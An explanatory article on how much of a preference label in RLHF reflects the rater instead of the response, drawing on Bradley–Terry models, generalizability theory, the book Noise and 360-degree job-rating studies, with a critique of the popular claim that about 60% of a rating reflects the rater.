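# How Much of a Preference Label Reflects the Rater Rather Than the Response

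## Preference labels and the parts of a rating

A preference label records which of two AI model responses a rater preferred, or the score the rater gave a single response. The rater is usually a person but can be an AI model. Developers train language models on large collections of these labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for teaching qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can write down as a formula. Raters often disagree, so a label depends partly on who gave it and when. Psychologists who study examinations and job appraisals have measured this dependence for decades, and have often found that the rater accounts for more of an appraisal score than the employee does. Much of their method also applies to preference labels.

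*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates disagreement about length with a pair of responses from MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the individual's taste.

Suppose one rater picks the long response and another picks the short one. The stored label doesn't show why the first rater chose the long one. The long response may be better, in the sense that most people would choose it. Or this rater may like thorough answers and would pick the longer text again tomorrow, whatever others think. Or perhaps the rater was tired, skimmed both texts and would choose differently on another day.

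Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of the pairs in two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Based on their own reading of the pairs, they attributed most of the disagreement to individual taste and vague prompts, and much less to mistakes. A reader can often see why two people might prefer different responses, but not whether either person would make the same choice a week later.

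### How labels shape a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. In the second stage, they ask raters to compare responses to the same prompt, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write ideal ones. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. In the last stage, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model of the first stage.

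During that last stage, the reward model scores the language model's responses in place of the raters, so its errors and the raters' tastes it has learned affect the final model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that a rater prefers the first:

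$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward does not change them.

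The formula includes the prompt and each response, but not the rater. Developers pool many people's labels into one data set, and Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, points out that the standard training objective drops the index that identifies who gave each label. The reward model then fits an average rater who may not match any actual person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators as one way real data violate the Bradley–Terry assumption of a single reward function.

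The same reward gap can result from firm disagreement among raters or from near-indifference in all of them. If 60 of 100 raters choose the long answer about the necklace, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether 60 raters had a firm, stable preference for long answers and 40 for short ones, or all 100 had the same weak preference for the long answer and each chose it 60% of the time, largely by chance.

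Developers often discard further detail before training. Many replace the separate labels with a majority vote, which removes the 60:40 ratio. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some early projects let raters grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a binary signal for the reward model.

### The parts of a score

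The different influences are easier to see in scores than in choices. Suppose that raters score responses from 1 to 10. The scores will spread out around their average, and statisticians measure the spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The aim is to divide this variance among its causes. The simplest model for doing so treats each score as a sum:

score = average + response + rater severity + rater-by-response + noise

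In symbols, the score that rater $j$ gives response $i$ on occasion $t$ is

$$X_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

The term $\mu$ is the average rating over all responses, raters and occasions. The response term $a_i$, the shared component, is how far response $i$'s rating, averaged over many raters, is above or below $\mu$. It captures the differences between responses on which raters agree. Severity, $b_j$, is rater $j$'s habit of scoring everything lower or higher than other raters do. The rater-by-response term $c_{ij}$, the personal component, is rater $j$'s stable liking or dislike for response $i$ that other raters do not share. Noise, $e_{ijt}$, is the part of a rating that does not recur when the same rater judges the same response again.

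If these terms are independent, the total variance is the sum of their separate variances, which are called variance components. Researchers who study job appraisal often report severity and the personal component together as the "idiosyncratic rater effect". They may also add a source effect, which is a view of the employee shared by raters in the same role, such as peers or bosses.

Three invented raters, Ines, Omar and Ruth, each score four responses twice, some weeks apart. Each cell shows the first and second scores.

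| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 8, 6 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 2, 4 | 6 |
| Omar | 8, 10 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 2 | 5 |
| Ruth | 6, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 6 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| Response's average | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The overall average is 5. Response A is 2 points above it, D is 2 points below, and B and C are equal to it. The squares of these distances are 4, 0, 0 and 4, and their average, 2, is the variance of the shared component. Ines scores 1 point above the overall average and Ruth 1 point below it, so the variance of severity is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

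For the personal component, compare each rater's average for a response with what the response and the rater's severity would predict. B is an average response and Ines is lenient by 1 point, which predicts 5 + 0 + 1 = 6. Her two scores for B average 8. She likes B by 2 points more than her general leniency explains. The same subtraction for every cell gives:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
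|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Omar | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ruth | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Every row and column adds up to zero, because the averages already account for anything general about a rater or a response. The squared entries average 1.33, which is the variance of the personal component. The rest is noise. Each score lies 1 point above or below its cell's average, so the noise variance is 1. Ines's second score for B, for example, breaks down as 9 = 5 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 1. The four variances add up to 5, which is also the variance of the 24 scores computed directly. The shared component makes up 40% of the total, severity 13%, the personal component 27% and noise 20%.

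Noise alone can reverse a choice. Ines gave A an 8 and B a 7 at the first sitting, then gave A a 6 and B a 9 at the second. A data set with only her first sitting would contain a label favoring A, even though she likes B better on average.

Those percentages describe only these 24 scores. To estimate how raters and responses vary in general, the analyst has to correct them, because averages over a few scores still contain noise. With two scores per cell, the distances from the cell average understate the noise variance by half, so the estimate rises from 1 to 2. Half of that corrected variance also remains in each cell average, where it counts as personal taste until the analyst subtracts it. The standard correction, by analysis of variance, gives roughly 1.8 for responses, 0.3 for severity, 1.7 for personal taste and 2.0 for noise. The shared part falls from 40% to 31% of the total. A stable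 estimate would need many more than three raters and four responses.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is the general form of this exercise. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and set it out in a book in 1972. *Generalizability Theory* (Verhelst, 2004) introduces it through a gap in older test theory, which defined measurement error in terms of repeated tests under "similar" conditions without specifying which conditions had to stay the same. If the same lenient teacher grades a pupil every time, the leniency recurs at every repetition and counts as part of the pupil's true score, but if any teacher might grade the next test, the same leniency counts as error.

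In generalizability theory, the analyst must state which conditions may change. A set of similar conditions, such as raters or occasions, is called a facet, and what is being measured, here the response, is called the object of measurement. The analyst treats the raters at hand as a sample from a larger universe of acceptable raters and asks what average score the response would get across that universe. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that would recur under the changes the analyst wants to generalize over.

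The invented scores give different reliabilities for different changes. For a single score and a switch to a new rater, only the shared component recurs:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}} + \sigma^2_{\text{severity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{personal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} = \frac{1.8}{5.8} \approx 0.31$$

When the same rater scores the responses a second time, their severity and personal taste recur as well, and the figure rises to about 0.65. A developer who checks only whether raters agree with their own earlier scores could therefore report respectable reliability for labels that new raters would often contradict. Severity drops out of the formula when the goal is to rank responses and every rater has scored all of them, because it shifts all of a rater's scores equally.

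How well anyone can estimate the components depends on who rated what. In a crossed design, the same raters judge the same items, as in the tables above. In a nested design, each response has its own raters, so a high score may come from a good response or from lenient raters. Much practical data falls in between. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, describe a case where raters 1 and 2 assess one employee while raters 1 and 3 assess another. Only rater 1 links the two employees' ratings, and specialists call such a design "ill-structured". Preference data has the same partial overlap when each pair of responses goes to a few people from a large pool.

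A crossed design still cannot separate personal taste from noise if each rater sees each response only once. Without the second sitting, Ines's only score for B is 7. Even if we knew all the averages exactly, we could tell only that this is 1 point above the predicted 6. In the example, that point is a liking worth 2 points minus a passing dip of 1. A liking of 1 with no noise would also produce a 7, as would no liking and 1 point of noise. More raters would not help, because each would add another single score with the same ambiguity. Verhelst explains that the two terms in the formula then have the same pair of subscripts, so an analysis can recover only their sum, called the residual. Separating them requires the same rater to judge the same response more than once.

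Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this reasoning to machine learning labels and illustrate it with two annotators and two trials. One annotator marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive both times, and the other marks it as not offensive both times. Since each is consistent, they differ stably in how they read the sentence. In another example, an annotator accepts on the first trial that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but rejects it on the second, which is noise. The paper also allows for ambiguous items, on which even the same person's answers waver. The simple additive model leaves this out and assumes equal noise for every response.

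The method does not assume that raters have a large effect. Verhelst reports an analysis from PISA, the international school assessment, in which four raters marked answers to 15 reading items. In five countries, rater severity, the rater-student interaction and the rater-item interaction each explained no more than about 0.25% of the variance. Verhelst attributes these small effects to the detailed marking rules, but warns that unsystematic differences between raters might have gone unnoticed.

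The result was different when annotators judged the emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), the annotator's identity accounted for 29.1% of the variance from the random factors, the annotator's interaction with the sentence for 22.9%, and the sentence itself for 7.3%. The remaining 32.6% was residual. Unless the annotators judged the same emojis twice, that residual includes their stable tastes for particular outputs as well as noise. Preference labels are plausibly more like these emoji judgments than like the reading test, since raters often work without a marking scheme that defines a good answer.

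### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The 2021 book *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy expert Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, uses other names for these components. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". Their examples include judges who give different sentences for the same case. They use the word much more broadly than the additive model does, where it covers only the last term.

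Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's central equation:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the spread in severity between judges. Pattern noise is the interaction between judge and case. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) divides pattern noise into a stable part, which shows up repeatedly, and occasion noise, which comes from transient effects such as fatigue.

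| Term in the additive model | Variance in the 24 scores | Name in *Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| Response (shared component) | 2.00 | None: real differences between cases |
| Rater severity | 0.67 | Level noise |
| Rater-by-response (personal component) | 1.33 | Stable pattern noise |
| Noise | 1.00 | Occasion noise |

The squared terms in the equation are variances, so system noise² in the invented scores is 0.67 + 2.33 = 3. The 2.33 includes both personal taste and passing lapses, and a study in which each rater judges each item only once cannot separate the two.

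Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, used data of this kind, with at most one label per annotator per prompt, and they acknowledge that occasion noise is hard to isolate. Their formulas also differ from the book's definitions. They first measure pattern noise by the spread of the prompts' average labels, which in the additive model belongs mostly to the shared component. If annotators agree completely that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, this measure is still 0.49. Kejriwal and colleagues noticed the problem and proposed a second measure, based on how much the disagreement varies from prompt to prompt. This measure is zero when annotators fully agree, but also when they disagree equally about every prompt.

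## What studies of job ratings found

Most of the evidence on how much a score depends on the rater comes from 360-degree feedback, in which a manager's bosses, peers and subordinates all answer the same questionnaire about the manager. The manager usually answers it too. Companies use the results mainly to help managers develop and less often to decide on pay or promotion.

Mount, Judge and colleagues (1998), in *Trait, Rater and Level Effects in 360-Degree Performance Ratings*, studied 2,350 managers in a feedback program. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. The questionnaire covered three dimensions of performance: administrative skills, human relations, and technical skills and motivation. Each manager therefore received 21 scores, three from each of seven raters.

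Even without a statistical model, the correlations between these scores suggest a large rater effect. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When one rater scored a manager on two different dimensions, the scores correlated at 0.75 on average. When two raters scored a manager on the same dimension, the correlation was only 0.28. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) reports these figures and an even wider gap, 0.81 against 0.21, in a new sample of 22,420 managers. A boss's score for technical skill therefore predicts the same boss's score for human relations much better than it predicts a colleague's score for technical skill. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this pattern in 1920 as halo error, because a general impression influences all of a rater's scores.

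### Individual raters or groups of raters

Earlier studies usually included one rater from each group, such as one boss and one peer. If those two disagree, bosses in general may see the manager differently from peers, or this particular boss may have an unusual opinion. With two raters from each group, Mount and colleagues could test which explanation fit better.

Mount and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers propose a few unobserved influences, called factors, and decide which scores each factor may affect. Software then estimates how strongly each factor affects those scores by finding the values that best reproduce the observed correlations. Of the five models the team compared, the best had three factors for the dimensions and seven for the individual raters. The rater factors accounted for about 72% of the variance in scores. The team concluded that the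 individual rater mattered more than the rater's position.

The main rival model had factors for groups of raters but none for individuals, so it assumed that two bosses have exactly the same impression of a manager. As Hoffman and colleagues pointed out, such a model fits badly whenever bosses differ at all, even if they agree much more with each other than with subordinates. They refitted the models to the same data and found that the seven rater factors were correlated, with an average of 0.33 between raters in the same group and 0.19 between raters in different groups. The 72% therefore includes some opinions that raters share.

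Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated five influences on ratings together: the manager's general performance, the manager's performance on a particular dimension, the rater's tendencies, the rater's position and random error. The two samples had 2,350 and 2,142 managers, again with seven raters each. The rater's tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one sample and 53% in the other, and the two kinds of performance together accounted for 21% and 25%. One sample is the same size as Mount's and one used the same questionnaire, so the two studies probably share data, although Hoffman and colleagues describe both samples as additional.

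Hoffman and colleagues then analyzed Mount's published correlations alongside their own new sample. Their model keeps a factor for each rater, but lets the two bosses' factors depend partly on a common boss factor, and does the same for peers and subordinates. The common factor represents the source effect. For the bosses in Mount's sample, the individual factors account for 73% of the variance in scores. Each of these factors correlates at about 0.64 with the common boss factor, and the square of that correlation gives the portion that bosses share:

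$$\text{source} = 0.73 \times 0.64^2 \approx 0.30, \qquad \text{individual rater} = 0.73 \times (1 - 0.64^2) \approx 0.43$$

The last two rows of this table are averages from the same calculation for the other groups. All figures are percentages of the variance in scores.

| Study and questionnaire | General performance | Dimension | Source | Individual rater | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
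| Mount and colleagues, Management Skills Profile | – | – | – | 72 | – |
| Scullen and colleagues, Management Skills Profile | 14 | 11 | 7 | 53 | 18 |
| Scullen and colleagues, Profilor | 13 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 11 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, Management Skills Profile (Mount's data) | 4 | 6 | 25 | 49 | 17 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, Benchmarks | 3 | 8 | 19 | 62 | 12 |

Across their two samples, Hoffman and colleagues attributed 55% of the variance in ratings to the individual rater, 22% to the source and about 3.5% to general performance. A later review by Jackson and colleagues gives 57.6% for the rater, which is the average of all ten rows in Hoffman's results table, including two that are already averages. The published rater shares for the two samples, 62% and 49%, are not directly comparable because only the first includes self-ratings. Without them, it falls to 59%.

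The first and fourth rows of the table describe the same managers, but the rater's share falls from 72% to 49% because Hoffman and colleagues divided Mount's figure into what is peculiar to one rater and what raters in the same role share (the source). The total attributed to raters barely changed. Individual rater and source together account for 73% of the variance in bosses' scores, 73% in peers' and 76% in subordinates'.

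Scullen and colleagues also allowed for source effects but found them to be only a third as large, and the reason is less obvious. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the earlier analysis, a correlated-uniqueness model, which has no rater factors. Performance factors explain as much of the scores as they can, and the unexplained parts of each rater's scores are allowed to correlate with one another. This works well if different raters' general impressions are unrelated. If bosses and peers share an impression, the model attributes much of the overlap to performance factors, which makes performance look more important and sources less important.

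Hoffman's own model has the opposite tendency. It counts opinions that bosses and peers both hold under source, though most people would call them a sign of general performance. In Mount's sample, the boss and peer factors correlate at 0.88. With source shares of 30% for bosses and 20% for peers, the overlap is $0.88 \times \sqrt{0.30 \times 0.20} \approx 0.22$, or about 22% of the variance. The 3.5% therefore doesn't show that managers' actual performance hardly affects their ratings.

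The studies agree much better on how much variance raters share, roughly 30%, than on how to divide it. Hoffman and colleagues add up general performance, dimensions and sources and get 32% for their own study and 31% for Scullen's. A 2005 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, which assumed no source effects, put general performance alone at 27%.

The remaining 70% is harder to interpret than the additive model in the previous section suggests. "Boss 1" is a different person for each manager in these data, so the analysis can't separate severity from the personal component. The models also have no term for the occasion on which a boss fills in the form. If a boss marks everything down on a bad day, all three scores fall together, and the analysis attributes the drop to the individual rater. The last column of the table contains only noise that varies between scores on the same form.

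### Leaving out raters or sources

Some other studies omitted either the effect of individual raters or the effect of sources, and the omitted variance was counted under other terms. Jackson and colleagues reviewed several of these studies in 2020. Kraiger and Teachout (1990) had no term for individual raters and attributed 34% of the variance to disagreements between sources about particular employees. Greguras and Robie (1998) analyzed supervisors separately, so they had no source term, and attributed 24% to general performance, 28% to raters and 44% to a residual. Across the studies in the review, source effects range from 7% to 34% and general performance from 3.5% to 24%.

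Jackson and colleagues also criticized how Hoffman's team had prepared its data. Hoffman and colleagues picked two raters from each group at random and numbered them 1 and 2, so the analysis did not identify individual raters, and another draw might have given different results. The analysis also did not account for the partial overlap typical of real appraisal data.

Jackson and colleagues used generalizability theory with a Bayesian model, which can use partly overlapping ratings without discarding any. The model starts from broad assumptions about each variance component and updates them with the data. They applied it to two British samples. The first had 392 managers at a manufacturing company and 1,495 raters, who answered about 16 questions on each of four dimensions. The second had 342 managers from several industries and 2,636 raters, who answered about 10 questions on each of 24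 narrower dimensions. The ratings came from five sources, including the managers themselves, with about two raters per source for each manager.

In the first sample, general performance accounted for 20% of the variance between managers and source effects for 40%. About half of the source effects arose because some groups gave everyone higher scores, and the rest because groups disagreed about particular managers. All the terms involving individual raters, together with the residual, accounted for 25% of the variance in the first sample and 11% in the second. When Jackson and colleagues combined the questions into a score for each dimension, these figures fell to 17% and 6%. Jackson and colleagues concluded that individual raters have a fairly minimal influence on reliability once ratings are averaged.

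The terms behind these totals differ, which may be why the totals seem to contradict the earlier studies. In the first sample, severity has its own term, separate from a rater's view of a particular manager. In the second, raters typically judged only one or two managers each. If someone rates a single manager and gives a low score, we can't tell whether the rater is strict or thinks poorly of that manager, so the second analysis uses one term for both.

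### Averaging over questions and raters

The same team, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, later reanalyzed only the supervisors' ratings from these samples in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. The first sample had 244 supervisors for 392 managers, and the second had 397 supervisors for 342 managers. For a supervisor's score on one dimension, the rater terms and the residual together accounted for 70% of the variance in the first sample and 62% in the second. In the 2020 analysis of the same data, they accounted for 17% and 6%.

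Jackson and colleagues attribute the contrast to the missing source effects. With only supervisors in the data, differences between sources disappear, and the rater terms make up a larger share of the remaining variance. This explains part of the contrast, but the supervisors' shared view of a manager also merges with general performance. The first sample is consistent with this, since the 2020 components for general performance (0.064) and disagreement between sources (0.060) add up to 0.124, close to the new general component of 0.119.

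However, the rater components also grew in absolute size. The term for a rater's view of a particular manager rose from 0.019 to 0.141, and removing the other groups would not explain that. Jackson and colleagues had scaled each data set to a standard deviation of 1, so the components should add up to about 1. They sum to 0.98 and 0.87 in the reanalysis, but only 0.37 and 0.32 in the 2020 tables. The likely reason is a correction for partial overlap, which multiplies every rater term and gets smaller as the number of raters per manager rises. In the first sample, where each manager had about ten raters, the 2020 residual is a tenth of the reanalysis residual. In the second sample it is smaller by a factor of 27, which ten raters alone would not explain.

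If this reading is right, the low percentages from 2020 describe something close to an average over all of a manager's raters, so they do not show that a single rating depends little on who gave it. The reanalysis better describes single ratings, and it broadly agrees with Mount, Scullen and Hoffman.

The reanalysis also lists the components at several levels of averaging. These are the percentages for supervisors in the first sample:

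| Score | General performance | Rater severity | Rater's view of this manager | Other rater terms | Residual | Dimensions and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one supervisor | 14 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 43 | 7 |
| One dimension, one supervisor | 29 | 22 | 34 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| One dimension, about two supervisors | 44 | 17 | 26 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| All dimensions, about two supervisors | 50 | 19 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

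In the first row, the largest part is a residual that changes from question to question. Averaging about 16 questions divides it by 16, from 0.375 to 0.023. Severity and the supervisor's opinion of the manager do not shrink, because they affect all 16 answers in the same way. A longer questionnaire therefore increases the shares of the variance that come from general performance and from the rater. Only adding supervisors reduces the rater's part, and averaging two supervisors' ratings halves it.

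The level of averaging also matters for the study's summary, which gives general performance as more than 27% of the variance and rater-related effects as more than 49%. Each figure is the lowest value across the averaged scores in both samples, and the two come from different scores. General performance is lowest, at 28%, for one dimension in the second sample, where the rater terms and residual total 62%. The rater terms and residual are lowest, at just under 50%, for overall ratings in the first sample, where general performance is also at 50%.

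The first sample is one of the few that separate a rater's severity from their view of particular people. Severity accounts for 22% of the variance in one supervisor's score on a dimension, and the rater's view of the particular person accounts for 34%. O'Neill, McLarnon and Carswell (2015), as reported in the 2020 review, found 23% and 25%. Severity is therefore a large part of the idiosyncratic rater effect in both studies. This matters for preference labels because severity has little effect when a rater chooses between two responses.

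### Agreement between supervisors

Other studies measure how closely two supervisors agree about the same employee, without separating the variance into components. The correlation between their ratings, called interrater reliability, estimates the share of variance that the two have in common. If it is 0.52, the other 48% is specific to one supervisor or is noise.

The value of 0.52 comes from a 1996 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, who combined 40 studies of overall job performance. They found a value of 0.42 for ratings by peers. Researchers have since used 0.52 as a standard correction in studies that test how well interviews or ability tests predict job performance.

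Newer estimates are higher. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples and uses a method that keeps the largest of them from dominating the result. The average correlation between raters is 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. Because the difference between jobs is so large, the paper advises against using a single overall figure. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) includes only pairs in which both raters directly supervised the employee. Older analyses often paired the direct supervisor with a more senior leader, who may know the employee's work less well. In the 22 samples with two direct supervisors, the average was also 0.65.

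Agreement depends on what the ratings are for. Speer and colleagues found agreement of 0.67 for ratings collected by researchers and 0.60 for ratings companies used in practice. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) found a larger gap, 0.61 compared with 0.45. When a score affects someone's career, supervisors may have aims of their own, such as rewarding loyalty or avoiding an argument.

The 360-degree studies show less agreement than these averages. In Hoffman's sample of 22,420 managers, two bosses' scores on the same dimension correlated at only 0.28 to 0.36. The supervisor reanalysis gives reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.36 for one supervisor's score on one dimension. Agreement is probably lower partly because the people rated were managers, since the meta-analysis also finds lower agreement about managers. Scores for a single dimension may also be less reliable than scores for overall performance.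 The best-known percentages for the rater effect come from these 360-degree studies, where agreement is unusually low.

Agreement can also be much higher. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Burke, Landis and Burke (2014) on jobs in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time and in the same situation. The provisional estimate of agreement between those raters is about 0.80. Two bosses who work with a manager on different projects see different behavior, so some of their disagreement may reflect differences in the manager's work rather than in how they judge it. Raters of AI responses are more like the raters in Burke's studies because they all read the same text.

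### The claim that 60% of a rating is the rater

Outside psychology, these studies are best known for a single number. Buckingham (2015) wrote in the Harvard Business Review article *Most HR Data Is Bad Data* that "61% of my rating of you is a reflection of me". The article lists 71% for Mount, 58% for Scullen and 55% for Hoffman, which average 61%. Hoffman and colleagues give Mount's result as 72% in one passage and 71% in another, and Buckingham evidently used 71%.

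Buckingham's company, TMBC, sold performance-management tools. Its white paper, *Performance Pulse*, has nearly the same sentence with 62%, citing only Scullen. *Reinventing Performance Management* (Buckingham and Goodall, 2015) also gives 62% for the rater, compared with 21% for actual performance, and mentions 4,492 managers. Scullen's two samples total 4,492 managers, but the percentages come from only one of them. The other sample had 53% for the rater and 25% for performance.

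The three studies behind the 61% average are not independent, because Hoffman's reuses Mount's managers and Scullen's probably does too. The average also combines different measures, since Mount's 71% includes the source effect, meaning what bosses or peers have in common, while Hoffman's 55% excludes it. Hoffman and colleagues put the source effect at 22% of the variance on average and 30% for bosses in Mount's sample. This was their main finding, and it contradicts Buckingham's claim that no other factor explained more than 20%. The company's website reproduced one paragraph from Hoffman and colleagues, which gives the 72% and 58% from the earlier studies but not the new results.

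The phrase "of my rating" is also a problem because the studies divide up variance, and the result depends on how much the employees differ. In the supervisor reanalysis, general performance accounts for 29% of the variance in one supervisor's dimension scores. If the managers being rated had differed twice as widely in performance and the supervisors had rated exactly as before, the variance due to performance would be four times as large, and its share would rise to 62%. The share of the rater terms and residual would drop from 70% to 37% with no change in how the supervisors rated. Likewise, raters giving preference labels will look more idiosyncratic if the responses they compare are all about equally good.

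The 61% also describes one person's rating, whereas companies that use 360-degree feedback normally average several. Buckingham says that no amount of training seems to reduce the rater's influence, and Hoffman and colleagues cite similar evidence, in which attempts to reduce it had either no effect or a modest one. But a company can still reduce each rater's influence on the average by adding more raters.

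TMBC proposed instead asking team leaders what they would do with an employee, for example whether they always turn to this person for extraordinary results. The white paper's evidence that the answers are reliable is that 70 leaders answered the questions consistently for 371 team members. Answers to the first two questions, on results and on teamwork, correlated at 0.76. But all the answers about an employee came from the same leader, and Mount's raters were about as consistent across different skills, with an average correlation of 0.75. In Mount's data, that consistency was a sign of a large rater effect. TMBC would have needed a second leader's answers about the same employees to find out whether the new questions reduce this effect.

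## When a difference between raters counts as error

An analyst can measure how much two bosses disagree about a manager without knowing whether either is wrong. Personnel psychologists have argued for decades about how to treat this disagreement, because the answer affects how well their selection tests appear to work.

In 93 samples that Salgado and colleagues combined in 2003, scores on cognitive ability tests correlated at 0.29 with job performance ratings. Ratings measure performance imperfectly, so the correlation with performance itself should be higher. The standard correction divides by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

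$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}} = \frac{0.29}{\sqrt{0.52}} \approx 0.40$$

The familiar estimate of agreement between two supervisors is 0.52. A researcher who uses it treats every difference between the supervisors as error. With a reliability of 0.69 instead, the corrected correlation would be only 0.35.

### The argument over agreement between raters

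Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, defend the use of agreement between raters. As Jackson and colleagues explain, they do so because it excludes four kinds of error that a second supervisor would not share with the first: a rater's leniency, the halo from a general impression, random slips and passing states such as mood. The reasoning treats two supervisors like two versions of the same exam. It assumes that each score is the employee's true performance plus an error unrelated to the other supervisor's error, so the correlation between the scores equals the share of variance due to true performance.

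Murphy and DeShon (2000) argue in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* that disagreements between raters are not random, because raters differ in their position, their relationship with the employee and their political motives. Jackson and colleagues give the example of one supervisor who mostly sees an employee with clients and another who sees the same employee managing logistics. The supervisors' ratings can differ and both be right if the employee is good with clients and poor at logistics.

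Schmidt and colleagues replied that Murphy and DeShon were confusing reliability with validity, or whether a score measures what it should. They also argued that the objections would rule out the usual measurement models for every psychological measure, a conclusion they called "nihilistic". In their rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon argued that a measurement model should fit what psychologists know about how raters arrive at their scores.

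Murphy and DeShon are right that a supervisor's personal view is not random. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, the 1996 meta-analysis behind the 0.52, found that raters were always more consistent with themselves than with each other. But a consistent view can still be wrong. In *Raters Who Pursue Different Goals Give Different Ratings*, Murphy, Cleveland and colleagues (2004) measured 19 goals that students had when giving ratings and found that students with different goals gave different ratings. A supervisor whose goal is to avoid arguments may inflate scores every year.

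In *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014) count about half of the variance in ratings as error, much as Schmidt and colleagues do, but conclude that ratings this poor should not be corrected. When they corrected the correlations for several selection tests, the tests together appeared to explain a suspiciously large share of job performance.

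### Comparing ratings with outside measures

Independent measures of an employee's skill can help show whether differences between raters contain real information. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, apply this test to the source effect, the view shared by raters in one role. If the source effect is only bias, it should be unrelated to outside measures. Lance and colleagues expect a relationship, because people notice what matters for their own dealings with someone. When a graduate student teaches a class, works with fellow students and attends a seminar, each group sees different behavior.

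In a 1992 study of 261 US Air Force mechanics, Lance and two coauthors correlated source effects with mechanical aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant and in the predicted direction; chance would produce about one. A later study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties largely repeated the result.

Hoffman and Woehr (2009), in *Disentangling the Meaning of Multisource Performance Rating Source and Dimension Factors*, tested whether raters in different roles notice different skills. Bosses, peers and subordinates rated 404 managers, all enrolled in an executive MBA program. At an assessment center, trained assessors also scored the managers on two role plays, a group discussion and a simulated in-tray. The table shows how the view shared within each group of raters correlated with the assessors'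 scores.

| Group of raters | Technical skills | Interpersonal skills | Leadership skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosses | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Peers | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Subordinates | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The subordinates' view was more closely related to leadership than the peers' or the bosses' view. The peers' view was more closely related to interpersonal skills than the subordinates' view, though not reliably more than the bosses'. These differences are the best evidence that each role contributes something of its own. The correlations themselves are weaker evidence because the three views overlap and all partly reflect general performance.

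The correlations are also small. At the largest, 0.29, the assessors' leadership scores account for only about 8% of the variance in the subordinates' shared view. Tests of personality and intelligence were almost unrelated to any group's view, with an average correlation of 0.01. An assessment center is an imperfect measure, so the rest of the source effect isn't necessarily bias, but the study doesn't show that most of it is information.

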